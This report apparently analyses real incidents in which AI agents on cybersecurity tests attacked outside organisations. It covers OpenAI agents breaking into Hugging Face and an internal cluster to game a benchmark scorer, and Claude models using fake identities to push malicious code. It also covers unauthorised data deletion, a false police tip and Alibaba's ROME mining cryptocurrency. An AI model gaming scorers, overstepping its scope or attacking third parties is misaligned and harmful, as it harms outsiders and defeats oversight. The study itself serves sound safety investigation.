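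The agents could not easily discover their mistake, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run before it could learn whether it had passed. Some agents near the end of their budgets tried to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others after they had submitted. One of them considered a more ambitious experiment of this sort but dropped it. It estimated that the method would help in less than 5% of cases, while the chance of spoiling its own submission might be more than 20%. These were rough guesses, but the agent was explicitly weighing the value of the information against the risk of getting it.

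The belief also led agents to avoid freely available information. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the calculated value for its own task, because they expected the scorer to find the value in its transcript. Some agents warned newcomers not to look. Good's proof assumes that looking affects the agent's prospects only through what it learns, but these agents thought the scorer would punish them for having looked. Schwarz's example is similar, except that his predictor really does decide how much money to put in the boxes according to whether you look out of the window.

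Working as a group gave the agents another reason to care more about the scorer than about solutions. If 700 agents were spread evenly over the 198 unsolved tasks, a solution to one task would help three or four of them, while a general way past the scorer would help all 700. Some agents took the group's interests very seriously. One agent still had a large budget when others urged it to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer. It had already seen the secret value for its task, and after hesitating it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by taking such risks.

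### Whether the two accounts conflict

Wijk and colleagues concluded that clues about the scorer seem to have mattered more to the agents than answers did. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI still says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. OpenAI's summary calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident, but also says that most agents already had the secret value and were worried about the scorer.

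Part of the disagreement comes from the word "solution". It can mean the secret value, which the agents could calculate, or a working attack through the intended flaw, which doesn't exist for an impossible task. It can also mean a record of another agent's attempt, such as the GLM-5 dataset. An agent could want such a record because it might contain a working attack or because it might show how a scorer had treated the attempt.

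This also helps explain why the first account seemed natural. Hugging Face had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. A log like that can show that an agent opened a benchmark file, but not whether it wanted an answer or a clue about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had written while deciding to join, so their account is better supported for the attack on 11 July. OpenAI's original account may still fit 8 July well, when agents were asking for material about their tasks and had only just started discussing the scorer.

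### The reasons agents gave for joining

Wijk and colleagues looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the peak hour for joining, around 8–9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. They had AI agents read the transcripts and tag every reason each of the 100 expressed.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
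| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. Since 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other runs, at least 86 were interested in both. This overlap makes it hard to say that agents wanted one and not the other.

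If the tags are right, hardly any of the 100 agents joined just to gather capabilities. Sixty-six were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, which could suggest capability-seeking. But all except three of the 100 were interested in the scorer, so at least 63 of those 66 also had a reason connected to the test. The same is true of at least 41 of the 44 agents that were exploring opportunistically.

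When the AI agents had to assign each agent one primary reason, they chose understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues believe the two reasons were often hard to separate, and that many agents in the second group may have wanted other agents' runs for some purpose besides solving the task.

These numbers are rough, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the tags carefully or improve the method. The tagging agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Given these limits, the difference between 97 and 89 is too small to mean much. The gap between 60% and 30% is larger, but the tagging agents had to choose between overlapping reasons. An agent's actual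 reasons may also differ from those it writes in its reasoning trace.

A more basic limitation of the sample is that these agents joined after others had chosen the target and found a way in. Their reasons explain why a newcomer would join an attack that was already going well, but not why PHASEONE10841 first looked at Hugging Face or why agents took source code two days later.

### Vague hopes and other agents

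Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. Wijk and colleagues describe them as broadly hoping to find something interesting and share it with the others. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators of the attack, wanted to find the hidden logs of agents that had attempted the same task. It noted that another agent had already searched GLM-5's runs and found nothing, but thought there might be other logs elsewhere. "Even if all failed," it wrote, "logs could have novel exploration." It also said it had a large budget and could help the others.

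JAN183411's search looks more like general search than PHASEONE10841's interest in one dataset did. The dataset that first drew attention to Hugging Face had proved useless to the agent that searched it, but JAN183411 carried on in case there was something else useful there. Its large budget made this reasonable even though success was unlikely. But JAN183411 was still looking for logs of attempts at its own task, so its search was much narrower than a search for whatever Hugging Face had.

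OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about what would help them pass ExploitGym and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This is the best evidence of capability-seeking in either investigation, but it is limited capability-seeking, because the group's main projects were still about passing the test. An agent that collects credentials to help hundreds of others pass a test may behave for days like one that wants power for any purpose, and we could tell them apart only by what they did after the test.

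Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. One agent that carried on gave as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

The agents did apply some limits, though not always the ones a person would expect. One agent had found email credentials and considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first it asked the other agents for consent. 38148c, the agent that had found both the Hugging Face credentials and the opening on 11 July, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed. Thorstad's point that an agent's other values may rule out a useful means holds here, but those values did not rule out the break-in.

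### What they took

Axios' *Scoop* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer assets the agents accessed were "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets". The files included a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive and a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. This is a very narrow selection from a site that hosts so many datasets, and it fits a targeted search much better than a general one.

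The material the agents took from Hugging Face itself is harder to connect to the test. They collected credentials for its cloud systems, private network, code repositories and internal messaging platform, and on 13 July they downloaded four private repositories of its source code. The private network credentials at least had a use, because they helped the agents reach the source code. It is less clear why agents on a hacking test would want access to a company's messages.

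The transcripts contain examples of credentials serving both purposes. One agent that had obtained keys to a cloud computing service noted that the board had no rule against using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they opened. One would expect this of a capability-seeking agent. Another agent considered whether it could use a private access token as infrastructure for its current task. Wijk and colleagues did not count how many agents treated credentials each way.

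The agents that took the source code may have been an unrepresentative group. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the researchers had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs. The agents that took the source code almost a day later were among those that remained, so the tags from the previous morning are a poor guide to their reasons.

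The agents had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July and, given the mass exit, many of them probably never had a chance to finish. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity partly to the exits and partly to the lack of useful results. Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents. This contradicts Scott Alexander's earlier interpretation that the agents stopped because their search had succeeded.

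### A coordinator that seemed to lose interest

One agent's behaviour is more useful for understanding when a search stops. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, and took over that agent's notes on 9 July. It then became the leading organiser of the group's attempts to fool the scorer, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents. The attack on Hugging Face was never its main project.

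This coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run the target programs for ExploitGym. If so, the agents might be able to replace the impossible targets with easier ones they had built. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why some agents believed in such a connection. The coordinator itself thought it unlikely but sent agents to look for one anyway. They found nothing, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack.

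The coordinator apparently lost interest in the group's access to Hugging Face once that access seemed irrelevant to the target programs. If so, its behaviour would fit an agent searching for something specific. The group had extensive access by then, which would have given an agent seeking capabilities a reason to stay involved. However, the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget or stopped for some other reason.

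More than one agent thought that Hugging Face ran the targets. A quarter of the 100 agents in the sample gave resetting the target as a reason for joining, and some thought that part of the scorer might be at Hugging Face too. Along with the mistaken belief about transcripts, these ideas made Hugging Face look far more relevant to the test than it was. Anyone trying to predict where these agents would go would have needed to know what they believed Hugging Face held, including things it did not hold.

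### The sandbox on Modal

The agents also broke into a customer's sandbox, an isolated computing environment rented from the cloud company Modal. Modal told Axios that its own platform remained secure. The agents used the sandbox to reach the internet more easily and later to attack Hugging Face. Someone who knew only Hugging Face's side would see captured infrastructure and might reasonably infer that the agents had been looking for computing power.

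According to OpenAI, an agent was searching for ExploitGym solutions on 9 July when it found an application on Modal that was running CyberGym. It got into the sandbox and looked around, hoping that an earlier agent there had solved the same task. It found nothing helpful, but it now controlled a machine with good internet access and told the other agents about it.

So the agent chose this target for what it might contain, and the group kept using it because of its capabilities. Agents had made a similar shift with Hugging Face in May, when they looked for a file there and then built a relay. In both cases, agents searching for something specific gained a capability they had not been looking for, and used it. How a system was later used is therefore poor evidence of why an agent went there. An investigator who started from the sandbox's role on 11 July would probably have misidentified the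 agent's motive on 9 July.

ExploitGym's close resemblance to CyberGym also shows how a search can spread from one organisation to another. The agents wanted help with ExploitGym, and traces of CyberGym were on both Modal and Hugging Face. An agent looking for general knowledge would probably not have chosen both companies.

### Weights and security knowledge

Neither report describes an agent trying to obtain model weights from Hugging Face. The reports mention models as a possible attraction only once, where OpenAI repeats its earlier statement about what the agents thought Hugging Face might host, and OpenAI gives no example of an agent that wanted one. None of the seven reasons in the sample of 100 agents concerns weights, and none of the thefts OpenAI lists involved them.

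This is reasonable evidence that weights were not an important motive, but they could still have been a minor one. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve automated searches across all their transcripts for behaviour such as deception, attempts to warn humans and help for other agents. None of the searches was for an interest in weights. An agent could also have downloaded a public model without attracting attention.

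The agents may have had a better opportunity to take weights later, inside OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, after losing access to Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no attempt to copy weights. On 19 July, one agent took control of the machine running its own test task, and 44 minutes later agents captured a secret value from the benchmark. At least some of these agents were still working on the test, even though they had far more access than they needed.

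How much we can infer from this depends on whether the agents could reach any weights. The cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents did their tasks, and it may not have held any weights. Also, some of the agents involved that day ran on a different internal model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that week, so there is no independent account of what those agents were looking for.

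The agents valued security knowledge, but they did not go to Hugging Face to find a collection of it. They discovered several previously unknown flaws themselves and shared them on the board. When they wanted a known flaw on 19 July, they checked which operating system kernel version their own machine was running and looked up a recently published flaw that affected it. An agent stockpiling flaws for later would have had no reason to limit its search to flaws that affected its own machine.

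## What agents went after in other incidents

Most of what OpenAI's agents looked for at Hugging Face was meant to help them with one test. To see whether that is typical, we can ask the same questions about other incidents: what task the agent had, what it sought and from whom, and whether what it sought would help with only that task or with many others.

### A stranger's project on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. The agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took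 the other 2 in a single run.

Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate choices of target. The agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

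During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 picked a GitHub project that had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches first and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine would download code placed there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. Mythos 5 only guessed that the project it picked was linked to the test network.

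Mythos 5 was trying to leave something in the GitHub project for another machine to collect, not to get anything the project contained. An agent can therefore target a large hub because other computers download from it, whatever it holds. GitHub holds an enormous amount of code, so from outside this could look like a general search for knowledge, but such a search would not explain the interest in this particular project.

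The mistake in the instructions explains only part of the behaviour. UK AISI says that in some runs agents acted this way despite having what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. That was the intended route, so the model could break the rule without involving outsiders.

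One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Like the credentials that OpenAI's agents shared, these accounts were useful for more than one run, though all the runs had the same purpose.

### What the follow-up studies found about motive

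UK AISI's first explanation was that the agent did all this to complete its task. In October the institute and Anthropic each published a closer study of the worst run.

Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses from the outside world, or asked it about the situation. Once they had added about four pieces, the model usually answered that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. Yet when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

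The model often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument for this claim. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. All the bad arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, although they say this is difficult to analyse.

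They are right to be cautious, because an agent that wanted access for some other purpose would have reasoned the same way. The choice of project is better evidence of the agent's purpose. Mythos 5 picked the project because of its supposed connection to the test network. An agent collecting access for general use would not have needed that connection, and would have done better to target software that thousands of companies install. The end of the run is weaker evidence, since the agent used up its budget while still pressing the maintainer.

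Anthropic replayed the same run many times without internet access. When the replays started from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum kept the model going. UK AISI made its 16 additions when the agent was already committed to its plan, so momentum would also explain why they had so little effect. If momentum matters this much, the time an agent spends on a target is a poor measure of how much it values what it might get there.

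UK AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, more than any of the other seven models. When they held back, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Those first three models might therefore attack outsiders more often if attacks became easier.

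### The tests at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first reported three of them, and the company found a fourth in August. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

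This incident also involved Mythos 5. A document in the exercise suggested that the fictional company installed software from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package there for the company to install. It needed an account to do that, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model then tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number.

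Of the test incidents, this one comes closest to Omohundro's chess robot, which would want money for books and tutors. But each item on the list was a means to the one before it, and the first was the assigned task. Anthropic describes the attempts to get money as brief, in a session of nearly 1,900 actions. Once the model had found a free email address, it went ahead with the package. The model seems to have wanted money for one purchase, but its attempts to get money had also failed, so it may simply have given up.

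Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically examine new software. One system exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a security company's live database. Mythos 5 had not gone looking for a security company, though one might expect such a company to attract an agent seeking security knowledge. It gained access because the company's scanner had installed the package, and the model treated such scanners as part of the exercise. Afterwards it started work on another package, which suggests that it had not found what it needed in the database.

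In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the task. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model did this in four separate runs. An investigator who hadn't seen the prompts might have taken four independent attacks on the company as strong evidence that it held something agents value.

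The incident Anthropic found later dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then broke into third parties' systems. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had little reason to try to stop.

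In the remaining case, an internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts. It had concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and it stopped when it realised this was false. In most replays it continued, so stopping may have been partly luck.

Anthropic found no evidence in these incidents that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and METR is conducting an independent investigation. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. But by September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI's first account of its agents' motives also needed correcting, so explanations from the first weeks after an incident deserve some suspicion.

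Much less is known about Meta's case. The press reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) groups this with other incidents in which models were prompted only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. This doesn't explain why the model chose that company.

Two smaller cases did not come from hacking tests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one of them, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police form for information about an unsolved murder, and the model filled it in with an invented sighting. The police were a target only because that page was randomly selected.

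In the other case, Claude was working on a statistics project inside Anthropic and got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. According to Anthropic, it took aggregate counts and did not access individual voters' records or the registration system. This is one of the clearest public examples of specific search, because the agent went to the place that had the numbers it needed.

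### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best candidate for capability-seeking is ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by Weixun Wang and colleagues, describes how they trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. During training, Alibaba's firewall reported violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

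The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Wang and colleagues concluded that ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. They say the agent had not been prompted to do any of this and did not need to do it for its tasks.

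ROME differs from the other cases because nobody has identified a link between the convergent resources it took and its task. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools, which combines two different explanations. Mining may have been instrumental, meaning a means to something else, though they do not show how it would have earned the agent more reward. It may instead have been a side effect, in which case the agent may have had no purpose in mining.

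Mining is also an odd choice for an agent that wants computing power, because mining uses it up. It makes sense as a way to get money, but only if the agent can keep the money and spend it later. The paper does not report that ROME spent anything or say who would have received the coins. Training episodes are short and separate, so an agent that cared only about its current episode would have gained nothing from saving money. An agent that cared about later episodes would have needed a way to access the money during them.

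The mining may have a more ordinary explanation. Criminals often hide mining programs in other software, so an agent that installs many packages could start one by accident. A task might have involved mining software in a way the team did not notice. Or the agent might have been trying things more or less at random, as models do in this kind of training, and reproduced commands from its training data. The alerts matched the agent's tool calls, which makes an outside intruder less likely but does not rule out any of these explanations. Wang and colleagues describe the incident only briefly and do not publish the most useful evidence, which would be the tasks and what the agent wrote before it began mining.

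ROME is good evidence that an agent can take resources its task does not need, but weak evidence that it took them so that it could do more later. It is even weaker evidence about which organisations attract agents, because ROME used the processors and the network it was already on, and the paper mentions no attempt to take model weights or information about software flaws.

### The cases side by side

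The last column of the table says whether what the agent sought would serve only its task or many others.

| Agent | Task | What it sought | From whom | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (UK AISI) | Get a secret from a simulated network | A way to deliver code to the network | An unrelated project on GitHub | This task |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Get a secret from a fictional company | A way to deliver code, then an email address, a phone number and money | PyPI and other online services | This task, though money has many uses |
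| Opus 4.7 | Get a secret from a fictional company | The secret | A real company with the same name | This task |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Get a secret from a machine it had made unreachable | Access to other systems | Third parties | Unclear |
| Anthropic's research model | Get a secret from a target machine | Access to accounts | Third parties, which it took for part of a replica | Probably this task |
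| Meta's model | Complete a hacking test | Unknown | Another company | Unknown |
| Haiku 4.5 | Do example tasks on random web pages | Nothing, it submitted a form | Philadelphia police | This task |
| Claude | A statistics project | Vote counts | A paid source of Georgia data | This task |
| ROME | Training tasks | Computing power, network access and perhaps money | Alibaba, its own developer | Many tasks, if it had a purpose |

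Where we know why an agent chose an outside organisation, it was usually following a clue in its task, such as a company's name or a machine that contacted GitHub. An agent with a different assignment would have had no use for these clues.

### Which incidents come to light

The table contains only cases that somebody noticed and then made public. Both steps favour certain kinds of behaviour, so the table is not a fair sample of what agents do. Unusual network traffic alerted UK AISI and Alibaba, for example, but an agent that quietly downloaded a public model, or read a public list of software flaws for later use, would probably not have set off an alarm.

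Searches of old records can miss incidents in similar ways. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as those four. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. This method is suited to finding agents that attack outsiders, but it could easily miss one that gathers credentials or computing power inside the company's own network, which is roughly what ROME did. UK AISI had searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

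Most of the cases come from hacking tests, which exaggerate how often agents in general seek access, because these agents were told to break into computers. The tests also understate capability-seeking, because each has a single hidden item to find and a definite end, which favours specific search and leaves an agent few uses for anything else. An agent that ran a business for a year would have many more uses for money, spare computing power and passwords, so the near-absence of capability-seeking from the table is weak evidence about agents of that kind.

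Many of the agents were also stuck, like many of OpenAI's, which gave them more reason to go elsewhere. An agent that finished its work and kept a password it no longer needed would be better evidence of capability-seeking, but a tester might well record the run as a success and never read the transcript.

UK AISI and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and Anthropic says the filters would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The number of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often they would happen in ordinary use. The lack of filters probably had less effect on which targets the agents chose, since a filter can stop an agent from reaching an organisation without changing why the agent was interested in it.

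Tests may also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of the UK AISI simulations checked for this. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less, but Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training. If much of it comes from recognising tests, future tests will produce fewer incidents like these even if agents would still go after the same things in real work.

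## Whether goals explain the choice of target or only make a good story

Suppose an AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the program that monitors it. The agent may have been scheming, or it may have been confused and made a mistake. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues use this example in *Why Did My Model Do That?* to argue that investigators need good ways to tell the two cases apart, because they need different fixes. The choice of Hugging Face raises a similar problem. The agents might have gone there for clues about a scorer, but they might also have been repeating a habit, following each other or trying whatever was easiest to get into.

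### When a goal explanation is worth having

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's material state. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what it would rationally do. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player often can by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

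For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. It doesn't also need consciousness or an inner voice. But we can take the same stance towards things whose behaviour it doesn't help us predict. Dennett joked that the lectern in his lecture hall might believe it was at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

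"The agents went to Hugging Face because they wanted something there" is an explanation of the lectern kind. It would fit whatever they took and whenever they left. A goal explanation becomes useful when it commits us to something we could get wrong, such as what the agents would ignore or what they would do if they changed their minds about how the test worked. We can put this as a rule for updating odds:

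*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the goal explains the choice ÷ chance of the evidence if something simpler does)*

What agents take can be much stronger evidence of a specific search than where they go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 1 to 4 that the agents were searching for something specific rather than going wherever it was easy to break in. If a visit to Hugging Face was 30% likely on either explanation, the visit leaves the odds at 1 to 4. Suppose the agents then take only files from related benchmarks, which was 60% likely if they were on a specific search and 5% likely if they were just exploiting an easy target. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of a specific search.

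In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan warned against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony discover this by accident while looking out through the railings, then gradually get better at it. A visitor who saw only the finished performance might have thought that the dog understood latches.

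Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation if we have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. We have such evidence for current models, since GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly perfect decisions about whom to trust when researchers gave it all the odds. We also don't know which explanations count as lower for a language model. Imitating a human hacker may be no simpler than working out where a file is likely to be. The canon is therefore more useful as a reason to check the alternatives than as a rule for choosing between them.

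### Simpler reasons to end up at Hugging Face

The agents were interested in Hugging Face before they found credentials for it, so exposed credentials probably didn't draw them there. PHASEONE10841 asked for Hugging Face credentials because it had noticed a dataset there, and 38148c found some almost 26 hours later. OpenAI says they were in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so 38148c was probably already searching the site. Having a credential also evidently wasn't enough to make agents ransack the place it opened, since by 9 July they had a working one for another company's file storage and used that account mainly to store things.

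Another possibility is that Hugging Face was easy to attack because, as Alderson points out, so many of its services run other people's models and code. If that were the main reason, the agents' interest should have begun when they found a way in on 11 July, but it began on 8 July. Ease of access still affects which targets we hear about, though. OpenAI says the agents also attempted other attacks that failed. If they had been equally interested in five companies and only one had proved vulnerable, people would now be asking why they chose that one.

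Familiarity is harder to rule out. Hugging Face must appear very often in the text that models learn from, and models do prefer some sources by name. An agent acting on familiarity would think of Hugging Face early, whatever its task, and would go there even when somewhere else was more promising. Astral Codex Ten mentions a critic who called it bizarre to assume that Hugging Face would have the answer key, when there should have been easier ways to find it. If the critic is right, that supports familiarity as an explanation. But the agent that looked there on 13 May had first searched by filename and in several other ways, and PHASEONE10841 had a particular dataset in mind. Familiarity could still explain why the agent in May guessed Hugging Face.

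Habits from training are the best documented of the simpler explanations. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings until it had enough control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too. This kind of probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the internal research model. OpenAI also says that most of the cheating it sees in training involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files.

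A model with such a history might search outside websites whenever a task went badly, much as Tony lifted the latch. A rough comparison between the two models fits this. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from agents that used the message board. Of these agents, 1,074 ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and 122 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If about 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model, then roughly 62% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the two groups may have had different tasks and budgets. To explain why the agents chose Hugging Face in particular, we would also need to know that training had rewarded visits there.

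The best explanation for the size of the attack is that agents followed other agents. A follower would have gone wherever the first agents went, and might have given only a vague reason. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often took up one of the group's projects without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinator. So the 700 attackers did not all choose the target independently. The evidence about why agents chose Hugging Face comes mainly from the few that thought of it in May and on 8 and 9 July, before there was an attack to join.

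Finally, the agents may have been imitating human attackers, or AIs in stories. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that models' training text is full of human schemes for deceiving others and gaining resources, which models could copy. An imitator would do what intruders usually do, whether or not it helped with the test. The theft of credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform fits that, and so does the agents' talk of swarms and sacrifices. But an agent imitating intruders would presumably have taken more of the customers' valuable data than a set of benchmark solutions. An agent playing a rogue AI might also have tried to hide from its makers, and these agents very rarely wrote about avoiding human notice. Imitation may have affected how the agents talked and what they did once inside more than which target they chose.

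The table lists these explanations alongside the three from the start of the report. Its second column describes an experiment that nobody seems to have run, in which the benchmark files are on a different site.

| Explanation | Where agents would go if the files were elsewhere | Fact that fits | Fact that is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific search | The other site | They took benchmark files and no other customer content | They took source code and messaging credentials |
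| General search | Hugging Face, if it still held the most | JAN183411 hoped that old logs might contain something new | They ignored almost everything on the site |
| Capability-seeking | Wherever they could gain the most | Some collected credentials for the group | Neither investigation describes an attempt to take weights |
| Exposed credentials | Wherever the credentials worked | They used the credentials as soon as they had them | They asked for credentials before finding any |
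| Ease of attack | Hugging Face | Most joined after another agent found a way in | Their interest began three days earlier |
| Familiarity | Hugging Face first | An agent guessed in May that its exercise came from there | A particular dataset prompted the search for credentials |
| Habit | Hugging Face, if training had rewarded visits there | Probing increased during training | Many avoided an answer they could easily get |
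| Following others | Wherever the first agents went | Over 90% of agents on the board joined | The first agents had nobody to follow |
| Imitation | Wherever attackers or fictional AIs usually go | They collected credentials widely | They made little effort to hide from people |

### What the simpler explanations leave out

Strangely, many agents in the table tried not to see the secret value for their own tasks, though they could easily have calculated it. When one agent asked whether a newly invented trick could fake a successful attack, the trick's inventor advised it not to try yet, because a failed attempt might show that agent the value. Agents that habitually grabbed answers or preferred whatever was easiest would have looked. Imitation of stories is also an unlikely explanation, because there are probably few stories about hackers or AIs that avoid seeing the solution.

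The avoidance makes sense if the agents wanted to pass and believed the scorer would read their transcripts. The case is more persuasive because that belief was false. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the value, so if the agents had merely been doing what had worked on this test in training, we would expect them to submit it. So the intentional stance predicts avoidance here that the simpler explanations don't.

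The same goal and belief help to explain PHASEONE10841's interest in the GLM-5 dataset, but I don't expect a single explanation to cover everything that followed. The goal explains why the first agents were interested, the discovery of a way in explains the timing, and most of the agents involved were following others.

The goal of passing also fails to predict that several agents would give up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, tried to put it off for two hours, and went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. We could say that it had a second goal of helping the group. But if we add a goal every time a prediction fails, we can explain any behaviour that way, as with the lectern. OpenAI has a better explanation, from the design stance. It had trained its models to work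 together through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this habit spread to improvised channels, where further training reinforced it. That explanation could be shown to be wrong, for example if models without such training gave up their own chance of passing just as often.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

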